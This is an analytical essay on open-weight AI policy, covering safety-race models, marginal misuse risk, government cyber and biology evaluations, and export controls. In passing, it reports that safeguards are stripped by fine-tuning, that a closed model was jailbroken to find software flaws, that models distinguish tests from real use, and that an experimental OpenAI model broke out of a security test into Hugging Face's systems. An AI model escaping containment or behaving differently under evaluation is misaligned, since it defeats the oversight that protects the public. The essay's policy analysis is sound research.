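In the model, any safe victory is a success for the world, an assumption many advocates of openness would reject. A company or government far ahead of everyone else could use advanced AI to weaken its political opponents, dominate markets or spy on whole populations. A lead large enough to let a careful developer pause would also let an unscrupulous one do these things with nobody able to stop it.

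The model can account for this objection by treating the winner's abuse of power as an extra kind of disaster. With enmity 1, a gap of 0.6 gives a 60 per cent chance of avoiding an accident, and a gap of 0.3 gives 30 per cent. If only the larger gap lets the winner abuse its power, the larger gap is still better unless the chance of abuse is above one half. But if openness would shrink the gap only from 0.9 to 0.8, openness is better if the chance of abuse is above one in nine. People who trust the likely leaders will therefore favour secrecy in cases where people who distrust them favour openness, even if they agree about the risk of accidents.

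Published weights also make a developer's claims easier to check. Independent researchers can examine the model's internals, retrain it and repeat tests as often as necessary, without asking permission. Users of a closed model can do only what its developer allows, which CSET notes often severely limits outside audits. Companies also have reason to discourage findings that would embarrass them.

Safety research also builds on shared work. A university group that cannot afford to train a large model can study a published one, and others can check the group's results on the same weights. Many people can then look for flaws and fix them. If safety research depends on access that a few companies grant, those companies have a say in which questions researchers ask.

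Openness may also make the race less hostile. Bostrom thought that developers who expected to share in the benefits even if they lost would have less reason to put speed before safety. If openness halves the gap from 0.6 to 0.3 and halves enmity from 1 to 0.5, the risk stays at 40 per cent. If it cuts enmity by more than half, the race becomes safer. So the argument that openness is dangerous because it narrows the gap also needs an estimate of how openness affects enmity.

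CSET quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought that closed AI systems through which people get all their information were much more dangerous than any imagined catastrophe from misuse of open ones. If a few companies decide what billions of people can ask and what answers they get, that can cause harm before superintelligence exists. Open models give users, smaller firms and smaller countries an alternative.

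The arguments for openness are strong for models somewhat behind the frontier. A good free model limits how much the leading companies can charge and how far they can control their customers, and it is a useful subject for research. Openness is a weaker check on a leader that pulls far ahead, because that leader doesn't have to publish anything, and a follower with an older model and fewer chips may be unable to resist it. Outsiders could also get some of the safety benefits of openness if developers or regulators gave them enough access to unpublished models.

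### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Bostrom and the race models mostly cover developers, but publication also reaches people who want to cause harm and people who want to prevent it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines which of these two groups gains more.

OpenAI started a dispute in February 2019 when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but at first withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the manufacturer some time to fix them. The critics said that criminals would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University published a copy to show that withholding the model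 was pointless.

Shevlane and Dafoe replied that publishing software flaws works well because of conditions that other fields may lack. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and it reaches users automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so they learn little from its publication.

In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only simple remedy was to replace the locks in each building. Information about enriching uranium is an even clearer case of information that helps attackers more than defenders, since a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one.

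Much misuse of AI is harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone to obtain money. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but someone would have to monitor calls and deal with false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector, especially if its makers publish it.

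Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use the published knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A capable intelligence agency may not need the help, and someone with no technical ability can't use it. Who falls in the zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who had nearly found it. Code helps less skilled people who couldn't have written it from a description, and model weights help those who couldn't afford to train the model.

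The same reasoning applies to defenders. Large technology companies have many AI researchers and might have made the discovery anyway, so publication may teach them less than it teaches a small criminal group. But publication is valuable when it warns defenders of a danger they haven't noticed. A developer can also shift the balance toward defenders by preparing defensive tools first and releasing those more widely.

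Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers who are deciding whether to publish to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. They reject the common defense that somebody else would soon have published the same thing, because everyone in the field could use it. Their advice is good for a field that can agree on a rule, but it is harder on a single developer whose competitors will publish regardless of what it does. If that developer holds back, it may lose customers and prevent little harm.

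Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out economic and scientific benefits, which could outweigh the harm, and they made no measurements. Determining how much published weights have helped attackers requires evidence about particular models and kinds of misuse.

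## How publishing weights changes the risk of misuse

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model or step in when something goes wrong. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) treat tampering and uncontrolled spread as the defining difficulties of open-weight models.

### What the developer gives up

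A company that runs a closed model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters that check what users send and what the model returns. It also monitors for abuse and closes the accounts of people who break its rules. If someone finds a way past these defences, the company can fix them for every user at once.

Most of these safeguards stop working when the weights are public. Filters are separate programs, so anyone who runs the model on their own machines can leave them out. The developer has no accounts to close or usage records to read. Refusals are trained into the weights, so they remain in the published model, but further training can remove them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, and they report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable them. One skilled person can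 post an altered copy for others who couldn't have made it.

The developer also can no longer withdraw a faulty model once the weights are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but each user decides whether to install it.

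Some of the danger is accidental. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that users can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data. A flaw in a popular model can also pass into all the products other companies build on it. Five of the framework's authors work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, and three at Z.ai, a developer that publishes open-weight models.

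Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mostly from people with substantial computing power and expertise, because the largest models need so much hardware. A company that hosts such a model can filter requests and check who its customers are. But these precautions cover only its own service, and a customer who dislikes them can look for another host.

The best-documented harm so far comes from image generators. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The evidence on text models is thinner. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by July 2025, but warned in *Beyond the Binary* against treating that as proof of safety. Bengio and colleagues note that much of the evidence that criminals and state-linked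 groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses. Nobody has comparable records for downloaded models, so published cases probably understate how often people misuse them.

### Marginal risk

Somebody who wants to cause harm already has search engines, textbooks, hacking tools and older AI models. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow:

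marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack and 20 succeed with existing tools. A new open-weight model would raise that to 26. The marginal risk is the damage from the six additional attacks, even if attackers use the new model in all 26. If the release also drew in new attackers, the estimate would have to include their attacks. If it helped defenders stop ten attacks, total harm would fall.

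The comparison should be between the model as a capable attacker could alter it and what the same attacker could get without the release. The published version with its refusals intact may look much safer than the altered one. Closed models should be assessed with their safeguards on, because that is how the public can use them. Otherwise, a release looks harmless whenever some closed model has the same abilities, even if that model's developer refuses to let people use them.

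How much publishing weights adds to the risk of misuse also depends on the attacker. A model might greatly help a small group with one trained biologist even if it adds nothing to what a state laboratory can already do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, which makes their results hard to compare. Zhang proposes describing each attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

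Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk has a weakness when releases follow one another. Suppose that five releases each add 3 per cent to the risk left by the one before:

1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 ≈ 1.16

Together the five models add about 16 per cent. A developer that withheld any model adding more than 5 per cent would have approved all five, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The models may also come from five companies, none of which takes responsibility for the total.

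Measuring every release against a fixed date would show the total, but it would be a poor guide for the fifth company, which could prevent only the last 3 per cent by withholding its model. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible measure of what one developer's decision changes. A government, or an industry agreeing on common rules, needs the cumulative figure. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers measure marginal risk and periodically check whether the cumulative trend calls for a stricter threshold.

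### How good open models are at hacking

Outsiders have tested open-weight models more thoroughly for hacking than for any other kind of misuse. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models of different ages.

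The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. A technically trained person with little security experience could usually solve the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest call for ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

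The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. It used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines that an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even when it was released.

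AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. This range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose lag on the simulated network was evidently longer. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, because it has fewer networks to test on and a model may stall because of poor planning rather than poor hacking.

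The open models were cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, about 45 times V4-Pro's $0.28. An attacker using a cheaper model can make up for frequent failures by trying more often, provided that failed attempts don't alert anyone.

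The simulated network has no security staff or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the results overstate what the models could do against a well-run company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. The institute warns against applying its results to anything except hacking.

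AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot published the weights. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (CAISI, 2026). It took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven of ten.

K3 did worse when it had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The best American models reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target's machine, for an average of 20 flaws. K3 reached it for none, though its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

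CAISI calls these results preliminary. K3's hosting allowed CAISI to run only some of its tests, and K3's overall hacking score is based only on the V8 flaws. CAISI also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public could not have got the same results from them. The gap is still striking for a model that ranked third overall on Artificial Analysis's index that month, so a general ranking is evidently a poor guide to how dangerous a model is in a particular field.

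The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. The White House's science adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a competitor training on the model's answers would get few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. If it is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones.

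AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on new simulated networks that had better security than The Last Ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one small company network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. There were too few attempts to show that either model is better. Each success with K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks.

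| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| AISI, newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months, or 5 to the weights |

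Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability shows a similar result. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI thinks the lag has stayed roughly the same since July, while both kinds of model have become much better at hacking.

K3.1 Pro also shows why the choice of baseline matters. Its release added little compared with what existing closed models could already do, but Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor users and block dangerous requests. For a criminal who could not get Mythos 5, the relevant comparison is with the previous best open model, and K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model that AISI found to be at this level.

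### Biology

Tests of a model's hacking ability are fairly realistic because a model can attack a real computer in much the same way as a simulated one. Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work that a language model can't do by itself, so researchers have to estimate how much its advice would help a person make one.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained versions of the model to do as well as possible at hacking contests and at biology tasks relevant to creating a threat, and gave the biology version web access. Overall, these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields.

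Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on one test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models scored about the same, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not advance them substantially. That conclusion helped persuade OpenAI to publish the weights.

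OpenAI was judging its own product, but it tested what a determined attacker might produce, which few developers of open-weight models have reported doing. gpt-oss added so little partly because DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published models nearly as good, which illustrates how risk can build up over successive releases.

AI models' high scores on written tests may be a poor guide to what a beginner can do with their help in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (about 7 per cent).

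The difference was not statistically significant, which is good evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 model could turn an ordinary beginner into a competent virologist within weeks. The models may still have helped. Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled estimate put its chance of success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the other group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Using AI could therefore have somewhat reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it.

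The trial also does not cover people with some training, who may gain more from advice because they can carry it out. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were well ahead of the closed models of mid-2025 in general ability, so anyone with the hardware can now get more help than the trial measured. A new trial would take months, and its models would also be out of date by the time the results came out.

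Closed developers have responded to this uncertainty by adding safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so when they released new models in 2025, because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong they are. If tests leave serious doubt about such a model, its developer has to accept the risk, remove the dangerous capability before release or withhold the weights.

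### Time to prepare

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time. When a closed model becomes able to find a new class of software flaws, companies with access to it can look for those flaws in their own systems and fix them before an open-weight model with the same ability appears.

Suppose the lag is five months. A hospital gets access to the closed model after one month and needs another three to find the worst flaws in its systems, obtain the fixes and install them. It finishes with a month to spare. If the lag falls to four months, it has no time to spare, and if its suppliers also take a month longer to produce the fixes, attackers can exploit the flaws before the hospital fixes them.

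Restricting the closed model is meant to give defenders time to prepare before the open release, but waiting for access can use up part of that time. A hospital that waits a month for permission has one month less to make repairs before the release. The company therefore has a reason to admit defenders quickly and in large numbers, but admitting many organisations also makes it harder to keep criminals out.

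Sudden progress in open models shortens the warning further. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new version more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploiting flaws, and its hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected. Both versions use the same base model, and all of the improvement came from post-training. Distillation and theft of weights could also shorten the warning.

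The risk from open-weight models can also grow even if their lag behind closed models stays constant. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and neither did K3.1 Pro or Mythos 5. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would bring an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. Martin quotes a similar forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027.

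That leaves organisations with old equipment little time to prepare. A company may install a browser update overnight, but factories and hospitals often have machines that they can't easily stop or that the manufacturer no longer supplies fixes for. For some of these organisations, the realistic way to prepare is to disconnect the machines from the internet.

Biological threats have fewer quick fixes than software flaws. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, improve the detection of outbreaks and require companies that make DNA to screen orders, but most of these measures take years. A few months' warning therefore helps much less, which is a reason to be more cautious about publishing a model with dangerous biological abilities than one with comparable hacking abilities.

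### What people gain from open weights

Private hosting is the most obvious practical benefit of publishing weights. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines, so patients' records and clients' papers never reach the developer. The model also works without an internet connection. This privacy also creates the main risk, because the developer cannot see when criminals use the model.

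Open weights also protect users from their supplier. The developer of a closed model can raise its price, change its behaviour or retire it, and companies that have built products around it then have to adapt, whereas downloaded weights stay as they are. For users in countries that might lose access to American services, this independence is worth more than a small difference in quality.

Open-weight models also attract many users by price, since a user can choose among competing hosts or run the model and pay only for computing. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall (2026), *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model for a language or profession that large companies neglect.

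Safety researchers also benefit from open weights, since some of their work requires access to a model's internals. AISI relies on open weights for some of its work on model transparency.

Open-weight models have helped defenders in practice. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open-weight models. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with American commercial models, but their safety restrictions blocked analysis of some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The filters could not distinguish studying an attack from preparing one, and this delayed Hugging Face's investigation.

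The economic value of open-weight models is unclear. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of it and had to reason from related cases, such as an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2 per cent to countries' output. The comparison is loose because programmers can read and improve open-source code line by line, but not weights.

Users could get some of these benefits from closed models. A closed developer can promise not to store a customer's data and can give selected researchers deeper access, but the customer has to trust the promise, and the developer chooses the researchers. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find special access much harder to get than those who study defence. Users of a closed model also still depend on its supplier. Most of the benefits of open models don't require the latest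 model. A year-old model is usually good enough for a hospital that wants to summarise records privately, and defenders have had time to prepare for that model's dangerous abilities.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can try to make a model safer before they publish it. The most promising method is to filter harmful material out of the training data. Removing the model's refusals would not supply the knowledge it never learned, so an attacker would have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

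The best evidence comes from biology. O'Brien and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from a dataset, then trained language models on it from scratch. These models resisted later training on about 300 million tokens of such text far more effectively than models given safeguards after training, and their other abilities did not suffer. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

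These were small models, with 6.9 billion weights. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many, and a larger model may work out more from whatever traces remain. Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering matter, but developers rarely publish them, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another failed. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that a user supplies or that it finds online.

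Filtering seems to work best when the developer can remove a whole scientific field, and worst when the dangerous skill is close to a useful one, as with hacking. Finding and repairing a flaw takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting it, and that knowledge overlaps with ordinary programming, which many customers pay for. Constantin reported that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, yet the model matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The cuts may have weakened the model, but it still reached the frontier of a few months earlier.

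A second approach is to make safeguards harder to remove. Some researchers train a model so that attempts to alter it fail or damage it, and others try to make it unlearn what it knows. So far the results are poor. Tse and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers defeated leading methods by training the model very little further, and say that unlearning has tended to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Developers can also overestimate their defences, because a safeguard that survives the attacks they tried may fail against a slightly different one. A realistic goal is to make attacks take more effort and resources, which could stop amateurs unless someone more skilled posts an altered copy for them.

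Some researchers want to confine dangerous abilities to a separate part of the model during training and leave that part out of the published weights. A developer could still sell the complete model to vetted customers. Tse and colleagues report that the method has worked only at small scale.

### Releasing in stages, or not at all

A developer can also open access gradually. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime it gave selected security partners access and tested its safeguards. Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws that it said it had found in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly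 justifying such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Staged release lets a developer find problems while it can still decide not to publish the weights, and lets defenders use the model before attackers get it. But two weeks is short compared with the months that many organisations need to repair their systems, and no one has shown that the delay prevented any attacks. Once the last stage ends, the developer has no more control over the model than if it had published the weights on the first day. Staged release would be more effective if the length of the delay depended on how many of the serious flaws people had fixed.

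Staged release is also most useful when a bad test result can stop it. Tse and colleagues propose three zones of risk. A developer may publish the weights if the risk would remain acceptable even after someone altered the model maliciously. If the risk is higher but tolerable with precautions, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. If the model crosses a "red line", such as a defined level of help with biological weapons, the developer should suspend the release. They recommend setting the thresholds lower than for closed models, because monitoring and account bans will not be available to reduce the risk.

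OpenAI's work on gpt-oss comes closest to the testing this requires, because it examined the altered model as well as the published one. But tests can reveal a danger much more easily than rule one out. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an evaluation may miss what they can do. According to Zhang, even Anthropic, which tests its models extensively, said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 might help a moderately funded state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could keep Opus 4.6 behind its own safeguards, which a developer cannot do once it has published a model's weights. A developer of open-weight models might never publish a frontier model again if it required clear proof of safety first, but it would probably discover a danger too late if it held models back only when the danger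 was clearly proven.

These thresholds are voluntary and separate from legal limits on release. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In Hall's article, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica doubts that restrictions on American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. Stoica is probably right that a single developer can't prevent an ability from spreading for long. But if its nearest competitor is three months behind, holding back a model still gives defenders three more months to prepare.

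## Restricting access to models and weights

A government that doesn't want to rely on developers' voluntary thresholds could require them to get a licence before publishing a model's weights or letting foreigners use the model. The model itself would then be the chokepoint. The United States tried this with encryption software in the 1990s and largely gave up after a decade, partly because the software was easy to copy.

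### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Officials readily approved only weak versions, typically with keys of 40 binary digits. There are 2⁴⁰ such keys, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student used a network of ordinary workstations to find a 40-digit key in three and a half hours.

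Strong encryption spread abroad despite the export rules. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters also printed PGP's source code in books, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

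Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley student, sued because he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had written. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking) and gave officials too much discretion. But the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't decide whether the export rules were valid. A year later the Second Circuit upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

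From January 2000, anyone could post encryption source code online after notifying the government. Under the earlier export limits, American companies had been losing sales to foreign competitors whose products were just as strong. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak encryption those limits had required for exports. The limits were meant for foreigners, but they also left Americans less secure.

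Frontier models are harder to reproduce than encryption software. A capable mathematician abroad could write a good encryption program from published papers, but nobody can rebuild Kimi K3 without thousands of chips. A licence requirement could therefore delay the spread of a model for longer, if it applied before anyone published the weights.

### Whether weights are speech

Judges treated source code as speech largely because programmers read each other's code, but nobody reads the weights of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They still classify a rule against releasing open models, or against offering access to a model over the internet, as an administrative prior restraint. One possible concern is that such a rule also affects what users can read and write with the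 model.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to make a ban last, and prove there that the film was unprotected. Export licensing has few of these features. Officials can take months, and the applicant has to make the case for approval. Vagle's advice is prudent for a government that wants its rules to survive a lawsuit, although a court hearing on a model's hacking skills would be slow and would probably have to be secret.

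### From monitoring to a control on closed weights

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department whether the government should restrict open weights. NTIA, the part of the department that advises the president on telecommunications, answered in July 2024. One option it considered was to have an agency review and approve releases. Supporters argued that restrictions would make it harder to misuse models trained on biological data, and would limit what "countries of concern" could build on American work. NTIA also considered how restrictions could harm competition and research.

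It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the weights then available or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, decide which findings would call for action, and be ready to act on them. That was reasonable when the best open models were well behind the closed ones and no test had shown them to be especially dangerous, but it left the hardest decision, how much evidence is enough, to a later administration.

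The diffusion rule of January 2025 created the first American export control on model weights, under the code 4E091. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and excluded weights their developer had published. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, so each advance in open models would have freed more closed models from control.

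The threshold was based on training compute, not ability. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 would have exceeded it, while GPT-5, which scored higher than either, would have fallen just below it. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

Because the rule exempted published weights, a company that might need a licence to send its weights to a data centre in India could avoid the requirement by publishing them. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. The exemption was easier to defend in early 2025, when no published model came near the threshold. The law didn't require the exemption. Even after 2000, Commerce required people to notify it before they posted encryption code, so it could have written a similar exception for weights.

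The Trump administration did not enforce the diffusion rule, so its control on weights never took effect in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, contrasted the administration's support for open-weight models with an earlier debate in Washington about banning them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

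### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten months later the same administration imposed a much broader control on two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary government testing before release. The order avoided creating a licensing system.

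Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Officials found the warning more credible because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main requirement was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report that quotes the letter. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain what danger the models posed.

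A "foreign person" in these regulations includes anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident. The order therefore applied, for example, to a French engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco, and to many of Anthropic's own staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

Even a passport check at sign-up would have left gaps, because many people use a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a sales tool or coding program may send requests to the model automatically. Anthropic would see a request from an American company's server, but not the Canadian employee who had typed it. Each business customer would have had to sort its own staff and contractors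 by nationality, which could take weeks.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was and how the dispute had begun. In Axios' *Scoop*, an administration official said that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked until national security agencies had strengthened their own systems. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its faults.

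Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If that is right, the marginal risk from this bypass was close to zero, since anyone could have used one of the other models. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they don't show what a better bypass might have released. Mythos 5 was unusually good at hacking, so officials had reason to worry about how well Fable 5's safeguards would hold.

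On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for his evidence. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard.

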